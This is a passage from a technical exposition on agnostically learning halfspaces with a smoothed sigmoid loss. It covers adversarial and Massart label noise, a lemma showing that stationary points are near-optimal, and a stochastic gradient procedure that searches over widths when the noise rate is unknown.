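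*Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* bounds the curvature of the sigmoid objective by a constant times 1/σ², so the objective can be less smooth when σ is small. If the sigmoid is ten times narrower, the gradient may change a hundred times as fast, and gradient descent has to take shorter steps.

### A very wide step

When σ is much larger than the distances in the data, only the middle of the sigmoid matters, and there S_σ(t) ≈ ½ + t/(4σ). For unit vectors the objective becomes

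L_σ(w) ≈ ½ − ⟨w, E[yx]⟩/(4σ),

which is lowest when w points along E[yx]. A very wide sigmoid is thus the unhinged loss again, and with Gaussian inputs it has the same minimising direction as logistic regression.

Convex losses reach the same limit under a strong penalty on the length of w. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015), the penalty keeps w so short that all scores are close to zero, where any smooth convex surrogate is nearly a straight line. For the hinge loss, the match is exact when the penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ ≥ R², where R bounds the length of the inputs. The resulting classifier can do well under random noise but remains vulnerable to far-point noise. On a sample from three points modelled on those of Long and Servedio, with 40% of the labels flipped at random, its average test error was 0%, against 42% for a hinge loss with almost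 no penalty.

### A very narrow step

As σ goes to zero, L_σ(w) approaches the misclassification error. For an example at distance |h| from the boundary, on either side, the sigmoid differs from the zero-one loss by 1/(1 + e^(|h|/σ)). For Gaussian inputs this difference averages at most 0.55·σ, so at σ = 0.01, L_σ(w) is within 0.6 percentage points of the misclassification error for every w.

On a finite sample, a very narrow sigmoid brings back the vanishing gradients that smoothing was meant to prevent, because only examples near the boundary contribute much to the gradient. With 1,000 Gaussian examples, the expected number within 4σ of a given boundary is about 311 when σ = 0.1, 32 when σ = 0.01, and 0.3 when σ = 0.0001. At the smallest of these widths, the gradient is almost zero for most w, and where it isn't, one or two examples determine it.

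The sampling error grows gradually as the step narrows. For Gaussian inputs and small σ, the average of S′_σ² is about 0.066/σ, so each coordinate of the gradient on n examples has a standard error of about 0.26/√(nσ). With 10,000 examples in ten dimensions, the error vector has length about 0.02 at σ = 0.1 and 0.24 at σ = 0.001. The true gradient on clean Gaussian data is never longer than 1/π ≈ 0.32, so at σ = 0.001 the sampling error is nearly as large as the true gradient.

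Feng, Ning and Zhao (2019), in *Nonregular and Minimax Estimation of Individualized Thresholds in High Dimension*, treat the width as a trade-off between this sampling error and the bias from smoothing. They estimate a linear threshold for one continuous variable, such as a biomarker, and smooth the zero-one loss over a bandwidth δ. At the best threshold, the sampling error of the gradient is of order √(log d/(nδ)) and the bias is of order δ^β, where β measures how smooth the variable's density is, given the label and the other features. For β = 1 the best bandwidth shrinks like n^(−1/3), so it becomes ten times narrower with a thousand times as much data. This result assumes a smooth density, and label errors chosen by an adversary may violate that assumption.

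### The far-point noise again

Recall that far-point noise labels the inputs beyond radius Z by a vector v perpendicular to w\*, and that at an angle α from w\* towards v the objective changes at a rate of (N − F)/π, where N and F are the forces of the near and far points. The derivation of that formula did not use convexity, so it applies here with the sigmoid's turning force,

D(t) = S_σ(t) − S_σ(−t) = tanh(t/(2σ)).

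As noted earlier, this force never exceeds 1.

Consider clean labels first. Since tanh(t/(2σ)) is the probability that a logistic variable z of scale σ lies between −t and t, and a Gaussian input in the plane lies beyond radius r with probability e^(−r²/2), the restoring gradient is

(1/π)·E[tanh(‖x‖ sin α/(2σ))] = (1/π)·E[exp(−z²/(2 sin²α))].

For α much smaller than σ, this is about 0.2·α/σ. For α much larger than σ, it levels off near 1/π.

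The far points have a share of 2ν and each exert a force of almost 1, so together they pull with a force of about 2ν/π. At ν = 1% and σ = 0.1 this is 0.0064. The near points alone pull back with a force of 0.19·α/σ, slightly less than the whole clean distribution would. The two forces balance at α = 0.0034 radians, or 0.19 degrees, where the error is 1.10%. Minimising the logistic loss on the same data gives an error of 2.6%, and no monotone convex loss gets below 1.7%.

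| Width σ | Angle from w\* | Error at ν = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 3.0° | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.8° | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1.8° | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.96° | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.19° | 1.10% |
| 0.01 | 0.019° | 1.01% |

As α goes from 0 to 90 degrees, N rises and F falls, so they balance at only one angle. The only other stationary point in the plane is the vector opposite the one at that angle, where the objective is highest because L_σ(−w) = 1 − L_σ(w). With this noise, non-convexity doesn't keep descent in the plane from reaching the minimum at any width.

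The advantage over convex losses grows as the noise gets rarer. For a narrow step and small ν, the angle is about 4νσ/E‖x‖, which does not depend on the radius Z. At σ = 0.1 the error therefore stays at about 1.10·ν for ν = 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, while the logistic minimiser's error rises from 2.6·ν to 3.7·ν. The gap is much wider for the heavy-tailed marginal with s = 3. With one wrong label in a million, every monotone convex loss gives an error of at least 41·ν on this marginal, compared with 1.16·ν for the sigmoid objective with σ = 0.1.

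### A trap in a thin strip

These results suggest making σ as small as the sample allows. But far-point noise was designed to defeat convex losses, and an adversary who knows that the learner uses a narrow sigmoid would flip different labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues warn that a small σ may put most of the weight on points near the current halfspace, all of which may be noisy.

Take Gaussian inputs, σ = 0.01, and a vector w at 45 degrees from w\*. With clean labels, the gradient at w is 0.318 and turns w towards w\*. Nearly all of it comes from a strip that extends 4σ = 0.04 to either side of the boundary of w. Flipping a label there reverses that example's pull, so the adversary can cancel the gradient by flipping examples that account for half of the total. The cheapest ones to use lie far out along the strip, because their pull is proportional to |x₁|. Flipping every label in the strip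 with |x₁| > c reverses a share

tanh(2)·e^(−c²/2) = 0.964·e^(−c²/2)

of the pull, which equals one half at c = 1.15. The strip contains 3.2% of the inputs, and a quarter of those lie beyond 1.15, so the adversary has flipped 0.80% of the labels.

The vector w is now a stationary point, although it is wrong on 25% of the data and w\* is wrong on only 0.80%. Logistic regression handles the same data well. The flipped labels turn E[yx] by only 1.4 degrees, and its error is 1.6%.

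With exactly this many flips, the objective is flat at w but decreases towards w\* on the near side, so a small perturbation in that direction would let the learner escape. Slightly more flips create a local minimum. If the adversary flips every label in the strip with |x₁| > 1, which is 1.0% of all labels, the minimum lies less than one degree beyond 45°. Gradient descent in the plane with small steps, started at right angles to w\* on that side, stops there. The region where the gradient points the wrong way is less than two degrees wide, so larger or noisier steps may jump across it, but a guarantee for every stationary point cannot rely on such jumps.

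The number of flips needed is proportional to the width, because a strip half as wide contains half as many inputs. The strip above requires flipping about 0.8·σ of the labels. An adversary who instead picks the examples with the largest values of S′_σ(x₂)·|x₁| needs to flip only about 0.54·σ. For Gaussian inputs and a narrow step, this fraction is nearly the same at every angle much larger than σ. An adversary who can flip a fraction opt of the labels can therefore set such a trap when σ is below about 1.8·opt, but not when it is wider. At opt = 1%, this threshold is about 0.018.

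Methods that train only on inputs in a band near the current boundary have the same limit. Balcan and Haghtalab explain that the band must not be much narrower than opt, because the wrong labels could then concentrate inside it. Feng and colleagues can let their bandwidth go to zero because they assume a fixed degree of smoothness. In the trap, the density of inputs with a given label jumps at the edges of the strip. Even if the adversary blurred these edges, the density would still rise and fall within a distance of order σ, so its slope would grow without limit as the step narrowed.

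Fixing σ at a safe value such as 0.1 avoids the trap when opt is small, but loses the O(opt) guarantee. Near w\*, the adversary can flip the labels of points that are close to the boundary and as far out along it as possible. Each flipped label contributes a gradient proportional to its point's distance along the boundary, which for Gaussian inputs grows like √log(1/opt), while the restoring gradient is only 0.2·α/σ. The angle α is therefore of order opt·√log(1/opt), the same rate as for logistic regression. With σ = 0.1 and one wrong label in a million, this noise gives an error of 4.4 times opt, compared with at most 5.0 times opt for the logistic minimiser under any noise.

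The width therefore has to shrink with opt but stay a sufficiently large multiple of it. Every nearly stationary point is then within an angle of order σ of w\* or −w\*, as the next section proves for all well-behaved marginals. A learner who does not know opt has to try several widths.

### The same strip under Massart noise

Random label flips weaken an example's expected contribution to the gradient but do not reverse it. If the label of x flips with probability η(x) < 1/2, the expected contribution is the clean one multiplied by 1 − 2η(x). Under uniform noise this factor is the same for every example, so the whole gradient is multiplied by 1 − 2η and every stationary point stays in place, at any width and for any inputs. The factor follows from the identity S_σ(t) + S_σ(−t) = 1. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that among convex losses only linear ones have a constant sum of this kind.

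Under Massart noise the factor varies with x but is never below 1 − 2η. In the strip at 45 degrees, nearly every example pulls towards w\* when the labels are clean. If the adversary flips each of those labels with probability 30%, the gradient falls from 0.318 to about 0.127 but still points the right way. To cancel it, the adversary would have to flip some labels with probability above one half, which the Massart model forbids.

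Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that under Massart noise with well-behaved inputs, any width σ up to (R/(8U))·√(1 − 2η)·sin θ keeps the gradient away from zero at every angle between θ and 180° − θ. The result sets no lower limit on σ and allows opt to be many times larger than σ. A learner who is sure the noise is Massart can therefore narrow the sigmoid until the sampling error of the gradient becomes too large.

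## When stationary points are near-optimal

With Gaussian inputs, an adversary can trap gradient descent far from w\* only if the sigmoid's width σ is less than about 1.8·opt. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a similar result for every well-behaved marginal. If σ is a large enough multiple of opt, the gradient of L_σ is close to zero only near w\* and −w\*. Any point with a small gradient therefore gives a halfspace with error O(opt), either directly or after flipping its sign.

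### The lemma

Let R and U be the constants of the well-behaved marginal and w\* a best halfspace. Suppose that

opt ≤ (R⁴/(2¹⁵U³))·σ, and set θ₀ = 4√2·π·(U/R)·σ.

Then every unit vector w whose angle to w\* is between θ₀ and π − θ₀ satisfies

‖∇L_σ(w)‖ ≥ R²/(32U).

Diakonikolas and colleagues state the bound with the constant 64, but their proof gives 32. None of these constants depends on the dimension, and the gradient bound doesn't depend on σ either.

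On a non-convex function, descent methods usually guarantee only a point with a small gradient, which may be a saddle or a poor local minimum. Here that guarantee is enough, so the learner doesn't need the global minimum. The path to the stationary point doesn't matter either, because the lemma concerns only the endpoint. Earlier algorithms needed an analysis of their whole trajectory, but Diakonikolas and colleagues remark in their Massart paper that for a general marginal of this kind it is unclear whether gradient descent moves steadily closer to w\*.

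The lemma allows any number of stationary points within θ₀ of w\*, and all of them are good enough.

### Reducing the problem to a plane

Since L_σ(−w) = 1 − L_σ(w), the gradients at w and −w are equal. It is therefore enough to consider angles θ of at most 90 degrees. In the plane of w and w\*, choose coordinates so that

w = (0, 1) and w\* = (sin θ, cos θ).

Then x₂ is the signed distance of an input from the boundary of w, and x₁ is its position along that boundary, measured towards w\*. By the gradient formula, a small descent step turns w towards w\* at a rate proportional to

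P = E[S′_σ(x₂)·y·x₁].

The full gradient is at least as long as its component in this direction, so a lower bound on P is also a lower bound on the gradient's length. The adversary may use coordinates outside the plane to choose labels, but this affects P only through how often the labels are wrong at each point in the plane.

Suppose first that every label is the one w\* assigns, y\* = sign(x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ). An input is helpful if y\*x₁ is positive, because it then turns w towards w\*. It is harmful if y\*x₁ is negative. That happens only when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs and

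|x₁| < |x₂|/tan θ.

Harmful inputs are those whose margin would shrink if w turned towards w\*. Both halfspaces classify all of them correctly. All inputs that w misclassifies are helpful, as are all inputs in the two quadrants where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. When the angle between w and w\* is 90 degrees, there are no harmful inputs.

### The ramp

The argument is easiest to follow with the straight ramp, which gives weight 1/σ to inputs with |x₂| ≤ σ/2 and no weight to the rest. For this ramp, the clean value of P is the average of |x₁|/σ over the strip, minus twice the contribution of harmful inputs.

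For the whole strip, count only the inputs with |x₁| between R/(2√2) and R/√2. They fill two rectangles with a total area of Rσ/√2. The density there is at least 1/U, so the strip contributes at least

(1/σ)·(R/(2√2))·(Rσ/(√2·U)) = R²/(4U).

A harmful input in the strip has |x₁| ≤ σ/(2 tan θ). Such inputs fit into two rectangles with sides σ/(2 tan θ) and σ/2, and the density is at most U, so they contribute at most

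(1/σ)·(σ/(2 tan θ))·(Uσ²/(2 tan θ)) = Uσ²/(4 tan²θ).

With clean labels, then, P ≥ R²/(4U) − Uσ²/(2 tan²θ).

Narrowing the ramp leaves the first term unchanged, because the strip gets thinner but its weight rises in proportion. The helpful rectangles also keep their length, but the harmful ones get shorter as well as thinner, so their term falls like σ². At an angle of 10σ, harmful inputs extend only about 0.05 along the boundary, however small σ is.

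The ramp's corners make it awkward to optimise. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) removes them by keeping the straight piece for |t| ≤ σ/6 and joining it to the flat parts with cubic curves that end at |t| = σ/2. The derivative is then continuous and still exactly zero outside the strip, so the proof can use the same rectangles.

### The sigmoid

The sigmoid gives every input some weight, but the weight falls exponentially with distance from the boundary of w:

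e^(−|t|/σ)/(4σ) ≤ S′_σ(t) ≤ e^(−|t|/σ)/σ.

The proof uses the lower bound for helpful inputs and the upper bound for all others.

For the helpful inputs, one quadrant in which x₁ and x₂ have the same sign is enough. Integrating in polar coordinates out to radius R, where the density is at least 1/U, gives a contribution of at least

(1/4)·(R²/(3U))·(1 − e^(−R/σ)) ≥ R²/(16U).

The last step needs σ ≤ R/8, which holds whenever θ₀ is below 90 degrees.

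At distance |x₂| from the boundary, harmful inputs extend only to |x₁| = |x₂|/tan θ. The integral of |x₁| up to that point is x₂²/(2 tan²θ). There is one harmful wedge on each side of the boundary and the density is at most U, so together they contribute at most

2U·∫₀^∞ (x₂²/(2 tan²θ))·(e^(−x₂/σ)/σ) dx₂ = 2Uσ²/tan²θ ≤ 2Uσ²/sin²θ.

A wrong label reverses the sign of an input's contribution, so it lowers P by at most 2·S′_σ(x₂)·|x₁|. The wrong labels have total probability opt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they lower P by at most

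2·√opt·√(E[x₁²·e^(−2|x₂|/σ)/σ²]).

In polar coordinates, the average under the second root is at most (2/σ)·∫r²t(r) dr, where t is the function that bounds the density. The tail condition bounds this integral by U/(2π). Diakonikolas and colleagues use the looser bound U, which gives a total loss of at most 2√(2U·opt/σ).

Putting the three bounds together:

P ≥ R²/(16U) − 2Uσ²/sin²θ − 2√(2U·opt/σ).

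Since sin θ ≥ 2θ/π, the second term is at most R²/(64U) for every θ from θ₀ to 90 degrees. The condition on opt makes the third term at most R²/(64U) too. This leaves at least R²/(32U), which proves the lemma.

The Cauchy–Schwarz step also covers labels that are wrong only with some probability q(x). *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* notes that q(x) replaces the indicator of a wrong label, and the bound is unchanged because q(x)² ≤ q(x). The paper also gives a shorter proof for the sigmoid, using rectangles for the helpful inputs. This proof needs only a lower bound on the planar density near the origin and an exponentially decaying upper bound, so the marginal need not have zero mean or identity covariance.

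### What each density condition does

Each of the three bounds uses a different part of the definition of a well-behaved marginal, and each can fail without it.

Without the lower bound on the density, there may be no helpful inputs near the boundary. Suppose the inputs sit at the four corners (±1, ±1) of a square and each label is the sign of x₁. This marginal is isotropic and every label is correct. The vector w = (0, 1) misclassifies half of the data, but every input is at distance 1 from its boundary. At σ = 0.1 the gradient is only 0.00045, so a learner would treat w as a stationary point.

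The upper bound on the density limits the probability of harmful inputs. Without it, a marginal could concentrate inputs where they do the most harm, about 1.54σ from the boundary of w and as far along it as the harmful wedge extends. If 20% of the inputs are there and the rest are Gaussian, a vector 10 degrees from w\* can be stationary even when every label is correct. Such a marginal exists for any small σ, with the clusters closer to the origin when σ is smaller.

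The tail condition limits the effect of wrong labels. Identity covariance alone isn't enough, because it allows a fraction of about q of the inputs to lie at a distance of order 1/√q. If these inputs lie along the boundary of w and have wrong labels, they lower P by order √q/σ, so a fraction of order σ² can cancel the gradient. The learner would then have to choose σ of order √opt or more, which would raise the guaranteed error to the same order. The tail condition in the plane bounds only an average distance, but along a thin strip it acts as a bound on an average squared distance, which the Cauchy–Schwarz step needs.

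Changing the loss doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that an earlier construction implies every loss function has bad stationary points on some marginal, even under Massart noise.

### From a stationary point to a good halfspace

A stationary point near −w\* gives a classifier that misclassifies almost all points. The learner can recognise it by comparing the errors of w and −w, which add up to 1. When opt and σ are small, L_σ is close to 1 near −w\*, so its minimum over unit vectors cannot be there.

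The best halfspace may not be unique, but the proof only requires w\* to have error at most R⁴σ/(2¹⁵U³). By the earlier inequalities between error, disagreement and angle, the angle between any two halfspaces that meet this bound is at most R²σ/(2¹⁴U²), which is much smaller than θ₀. All such halfspaces lie in one narrow cone, so a stationary point close to one is close to the others.

The last step is to turn the angle into an error. If w is within θ₀ of w\*, the two halfspaces disagree on at most (U/π)·θ₀ of the inputs, so

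err(w) ≤ opt + 4√2·(U²/R)·σ.

This holds for any width σ that satisfies the lemma's condition. The smallest such width is a constant multiple of opt and gives error O(opt). If the width is ten times larger, so is the bound on the excess error over opt.

### The constants

The proof establishes the right rate, but its constants are too poor to use for choosing σ. For Gaussian inputs we can take any R with U = 2π·e^(R²/2). The choice R² = 4/3 gives the weakest condition on opt, with U ≈ 12.2. The lemma then requires

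opt ≤ 3.0 × 10⁻⁸·σ

and keeps stationary points within θ₀ = 188·σ of ±w\*. For θ₀ to be below 90 degrees, σ must be below 0.0083, so the lemma applies only when fewer than about one label in four billion is wrong. Even then, the constant in O(opt) is about two billion. With the constants for general log-concave marginals, the condition becomes opt ≤ 10⁻²⁵·σ.

The true behaviour for Gaussian inputs is much better. For small σ, we can compute P for clean labels, then flip the labels with the largest S′_σ(x₂)·|x₁| first to find the smallest share of wrong labels that cancels P.

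| Angle between w and w\* | P with clean labels | Share of wrong labels needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.165 | 0.21·σ |
| 2σ | 0.242 | 0.36·σ |
| 5σ | 0.300 | 0.49·σ |
| Much larger than σ | 0.318 | 0.54·σ |

If opt is below 0.36·σ, every stationary point lies within 2σ of w\* or −w\*, whatever the noise. A learner who sets σ = 2.8·opt therefore gets an angle of at most 5.6·opt and an error of at most 2.8·opt. The factor of 2.8 stays the same as opt goes to zero, whereas the logistic minimiser's worst-case ratio of error to opt keeps growing and is already 2.9 at opt = 1%.

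Most of the gap between 0.36 and 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ comes from using a single number U for different purposes. The Gaussian density in the plane never exceeds 0.16, but the proof uses an upper bound of 12.2. The proof also puts the contribution of helpful inputs at 0.0068, which is about 47 times too low at large angles. Because opt enters under a square root, this underestimate alone makes the condition about 2,200 times stricter. The Cauchy–Schwarz step loses little. With exact Gaussian integrals in place of the general bounds, it still gives a lower bound of 0.38·σ on the fraction of labels the adversary needs at large angles, compared with the true 0.54·σ.

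Later versions of the lemma don't give better constants. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* proves the lemma for its smoothed ramp, with unspecified constants. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023) proves a version for a finite sample rather than a distribution, with opt measured on that sample. This version requires opt ≤ σ/(Cλ^C), where λ describes the density and tails of the marginal and C is an unspecified constant.

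### Massart noise

Under Massart noise, the third term of the bound disappears. Random flips weaken contributions without reversing them, so in the worst case every helpful input shrinks by the full factor 1 − 2η and the harmful ones keep their full weight:

P ≥ (1 − 2η)·R²/(16U) − 2Uσ²/tan²θ.

Opt no longer appears. When σ ≤ (R/(8U))·√(1 − 2η)·sin θ, as earlier, the second term is at most half of the first, and P is at least (1 − 2η)·R²/(32U). For the ramp, Diakonikolas and colleagues allow a width four times as large and get a gradient bound four times as large.

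Read the other way round, the result limits how far a stationary point can be from ±w\*:

sin θ < 8Uσ/(R·√(1 − 2η)).

This limit goes to zero as σ does, so the learner recovers w\* itself, not just a halfspace whose error is within a constant factor of opt. For Gaussian inputs and η = 0.3, the formula gives an angle of about 131·σ, but the true angle is again much smaller. Solving for the angle at which the weakened helpful inputs just balance the harmful ones gives 0.78·σ. With σ = 0.01, every stationary point near w\* is within 0.45 degrees of it and disagrees with it on at most 0.25% of the inputs, even though up to 30% of the labels may be wrong.

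Under adversarial noise, the thin-strip trap keeps the limit on the angle from shrinking below order opt.

Diakonikolas and colleagues extend the Massart lemma to strong Massart noise, where η(x) may be as high as ½ − c·|⟨w\*, x⟩| and so approaches one half at the boundary of w\*. They state that the gradient is at least c·R³/(288U) whenever σ ≤ (R/(24U))·√(cR)·sin θ. This bound cannot be right for small angles. With Gaussian inputs, a small c and a narrow sigmoid, the highest allowed noise gives P ≈ 0.8·c·sin θ, which goes to zero with θ. The proof assumes that the helpful inputs are at least R/6 from the boundary of w\*, but the inputs that matter most lie along the boundary of w, which is close to that of w\* when the angle is small. The gradient still turns w the right way, but a learner needs a correspondingly small gradient to reach a small angle.

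### Why a convex loss cannot meet all three bounds

The hinge loss shows where the argument fails. The loss max(0, 1 − z/s) on unit vectors is the ordinary hinge loss on vectors of length 1/s. It gives weight 1/s to every example with margin below s and no weight to the rest.

With clean labels, this loss does as well as the ramp. Helpful inputs within s of the boundary contribute at least of order R²/U, and misclassified inputs farther out add to that. Harmful inputs are correctly classified, so they have no weight beyond distance s and contribute at most Us²/(3 tan²θ).

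The difference comes from wrong labels. When w is close to w\*, an input with a wrong label usually has a negative margin, so it has weight 1/s at any distance from the boundary. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the damage is then

(2/s)·√opt·√(E[x₁²]) = 2·√opt/s,

instead of a multiple of √(opt/s). To keep it below the contribution of the helpful inputs, s must be at least of order √opt, and the argument then guarantees only an angle of order √opt. For Gaussian inputs, a more careful count of the damage recovers the earlier rate of opt·√log(1/opt).

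The same problem arises for every convex surrogate, because the weight of an example cannot fall as its margin becomes more negative. If a convex surrogate's weight on the boundary is of order 1/σ, as the sigmoid's is, then the average of the squared weight times x₁² is of order 1/σ² for wrongly labelled inputs. For the sigmoid, this average is only of order 1/σ, because the weight decreases away from the boundary on both sides.

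## Running the method when opt is unknown

The lemma lets the learner stop wherever the gradient is small, provided the width σ is a large enough multiple of opt. Since opt is unknown, the learner tries several widths and keeps the result that makes the fewest mistakes on fresh data.

### The procedure

```
Input: narrowest width σ_min, widest width σ_max, number of repeats k

 1  estimate the covariance matrix V of the inputs;  A ← V^(−1/2)
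 2  L ← empty list
 3  for σ = σ_max, σ_max/2, σ_max/4, ... down to σ_min:
 4      repeat k times:
 5          w ← random unit vector
 6          for i = 1, ..., T(σ):
 7              draw a fresh example (x, y);  x ← A·x;  s ← ⟨w, x⟩
 8              w ← w + β(σ) · S′_σ(s) · y · (x − s·w)
 9              w ← w / ‖w‖
10              add w and −w to L
11  draw a fresh held-out sample, with each x replaced by A·x
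12  w ← the member of L with the fewest mistakes on it
13  return A·w
```

Lines 6 to 9 run the projected stochastic gradient descent of Diakonikolas and colleagues, who start from a fixed vector. The geometric sequence of widths and the repeats follow *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals*.

**Whitening (line 1).** The sigmoid's width σ is a single distance that applies in every direction. If one feature has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the others 1, a sigmoid with σ = 0.1 is narrow for most boundaries but very wide for a boundary perpendicular to that feature's axis. Multiplying the inputs by A makes their spread roughly equal in all directions. For log-concave inputs, *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* shows that a constant times d² examples are enough for the whitened inputs to have a variance between 2/3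 and 2 in every direction, with probability at least 90%. This step ignores the labels, so an adversary who controls only labels cannot affect it. Subtracting the estimated mean as well would move the origin, which helps only if the best boundary passes through the mean.

**Rescaling (line 9).** L_σ does not depend on the length of w, so its gradient is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, an update can therefore only lengthen w, and the whole step stays outside the unit ball. This keeps the step away from zero, where the curvature of L_σ is unbounded, because the curvature at a vector of length r is 1/r² times its value at unit length. Rescaling afterwards leaves the objective unchanged. Without rescaling, w would keep growing, and each step would turn it less and less.

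### Why the learner keeps every iterate and its negative

Let K be a bound on the curvature of L_σ outside the unit ball, and B a bound on the average squared length of the gradient on a single example. A step of size β then satisfies

E[L_σ(new w)] ≤ L_σ(w) − β·‖∇L_σ(w)‖² + β²KB/2.

The middle term is the expected progress, and the last is the price of using one random example instead of the whole distribution. Since L_σ lies between 0 and 1, adding up T steps gives

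average of ‖∇L_σ‖² over the run ≤ 1/(βT) + βKB/2,

in expectation. This bounds an average, so it guarantees a small gradient at some iterate but not at the last one.

No general guarantee is possible for the last iterate. Drori and Shamir (2019), in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that no finite number of steps is enough to make the last iterate, or any other fixed continuous function of the iterates, a near-stationary point for all smooth functions in all dimensions. Their simplest example is a smooth function with a single slope between two flat regions. A run that starts far to the left ends on the left, and one that starts far to the right ends on the right, so by continuity some start in between ends at the steepest point.

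The sigmoid objective behaves similarly. With clean Gaussian data and exact gradients, a run that starts at −w\* stays there, while a run that starts at right angles to w\* approaches w\*. For any large fixed number of steps, some start in between leads to a last iterate at right angles to w\*, where the error is 50%. That run stays near −w\* for most of its steps because the gradient there is small. Only the negatives of these iterates are good classifiers, so the learner must keep the negatives as candidates too. It can compute the error of −w directly from the error of w.

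### The final choice

The learner can't easily tell which iterate has a small gradient, because estimating a gradient in d dimensions takes many examples. Counting an iterate's mistakes takes fewer examples, and *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* notes that this step needs no assumption about the inputs.

The sigmoid objective would be a poor criterion here because its value depends on the width. On clean Gaussian data, L_σ(w\*) is about 0.055 at σ = 0.1 and 0.0055 at σ = 0.01 for the same classifier. The zero-one loss does not depend on σ, so it can be used to compare candidates trained at different widths. The held-out examples must be fresh, because each candidate depends on the examples that trained it.

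By Hoeffding's inequality, choosing among the candidates takes on the order of log(d/ε)/ε² held-out examples. For ε = 0.05 and 100 million candidates, 19,000 examples are enough to estimate every candidate's error to within 2.5 percentage points with probability 99%, so the chosen candidate's error is within 5 points of the best candidate's.

With 16 million iterates in 100 dimensions, however, testing them all takes about 3 × 10¹³ multiplications, nearly 200 times as many as the training run, including its whitening. The learner can test a random subset instead. At least half of the iterates have a squared gradient no more than twice the average, so the probability that 20 randomly chosen iterates all fall outside this half is at most one in a million. The learner then has to make the run long enough for twice the average to be below the threshold.

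### How many examples it takes

The best step size in the bound above is β = √(2/(KBT)), which makes the right-hand side √(2KB/T). To bring this below ρ², where ρ is the gradient threshold, the learner needs

T = 2KB/ρ⁴

steps. In their Massart paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that one can take K = 6/σ + 12/σ² and B = 4d/σ². The dimension enters through B, because a single example pushes w in all d − 1 directions along the boundary, of which only one leads towards w\*. The lemma allows a constant ρ, so T is of order d/σ⁴. The narrowest width is of order ε, and each step uses one example, so the total is Õ(d/ε⁴).

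The theorem guarantees success with Cd/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and ε = 0.05, d/ε⁴ is 16 million. With the values of K and B above and a threshold of ρ = 0.1, C is about a million.

To get from an average to a high probability of success, the Massart paper uses a concentration inequality for independent variables, but each iterate depends on the one before. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* relies on the same result. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* avoids the problem by making the run long enough to bring the expected average below ρ²/4. By Markov's inequality, each run then contains a good iterate with probability at least 3/4, so the probability that four independent runs all fail is at most 0.4%.

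### A sharper count

The rate d/σ⁴ is higher than necessary for well-behaved inputs. Only a fraction of order σ of these inputs lies where the sigmoid is steep, but both analyses bound K and B using only the covariance of the inputs, which allows for all of them lying there. Using the smaller fraction, the average of S′_σ² times the square of any one coordinate along the boundary is of order 1/σ, as in the proof of the lemma, and B is of order d/σ. By the same reasoning, K is of order 1/σ. The descent argument then requires only order d/σ² steps, or Õ(d/ε²) examples in total.

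For Gaussian inputs and a narrow sigmoid, K is about 0.2/σ and B is about 0.066·d/σ. When the labels are clean, we can also track the angle between w and w\* directly. At large angles the gradient has length 1/π, so turning w through 90 degrees takes about 5/β steps, or d/σ² steps when β = 5σ²/d. After that, the randomness of the examples keeps w at an angle of about σ from w\*.

| Method of counting, for d = 100 and σ = 0.05 | Steps in one run |
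|---|---|
| C·d/σ⁴, constant unspecified | C × 16 million |
| 2KB/ρ⁴ with the published K and B, ρ = 0.1 | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| 2KB/ρ⁴ with the Gaussian K and B, ρ = 0.1 | 11 million |
| Following the angle, clean Gaussian data | 40,000 |

The last figure comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and label noise would slow the run. Neither the Massart paper nor the 2026 analysis contains simulations that could test the figure.

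Known lower bounds for stochastic gradient methods do not rule out d/ε² here, although Diakonikolas and colleagues remark that, given those bounds, their dependence on ε seems tight for this approach. The bounds are in terms of the threshold ρ. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that on some smooth functions every stochastic gradient method needs order ρ⁻⁴ gradients, or ρ⁻³ if the noisy gradients also vary smoothly on average. Here ρ is constant, and the powers of ε come from K and B.

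### Choosing the widths

Diakonikolas and colleagues use an evenly spaced grid of order 1/ε widths and search it by bisection, checking at each width whether the error has gone down. This requires only about log(1/ε) widths, but the proof doesn't fully justify it. The lemma bounds the error at each safe width by opt + O(σ), which doesn't show that the actual error falls steadily as σ shrinks towards the best width. If one run happens to do no better than a wider one, the search may return to wider widths and never try the narrower ones that would have worked.

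For Gaussian inputs, bisection is valid with a different test, which checks whether the better of w and −w has an error of at most σ. If opt is below 0.36σ, every stationary point is within 2σ of w\* or −w\*, so this error is at most 0.36σ + 2σ/π, which is just under σ. Failing the test therefore shows that opt is at least 0.36σ, apart from sampling error and incomplete convergence. If the test succeeds at 2σ and fails at σ, the error at 2σ is at most 5.6 times opt. For other marginals, the learner would need to know the corresponding constants.

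Running every width in a geometric grid is safer because it requires neither monotonicity nor these constants. It also takes few more steps than running the narrowest width alone. If the number of steps grows like 1/σ⁴ and each width is half the previous one, the total is 1 + 1/16 + 1/256 + …, or 1.07 times the steps for the narrowest width. At the sharper rate of 1/σ², the total is 1.33 times. For ε = 0.05, the grid 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 has five widths, about as many as bisection would try among 20 evenly spaced ones.

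Searching over a grid of widths makes the constant in the error bound slightly worse. With Gaussian inputs and a narrow sigmoid, the ideal width of 2.8·opt guarantees an error of at most 2.8·opt. If consecutive widths in the grid differ by a factor of 2, the search may miss the ideal width by almost that factor, which raises the bound to 4.5·opt. A factor of √2 gives a bound of 3.5·opt.

### Starting from the previous width

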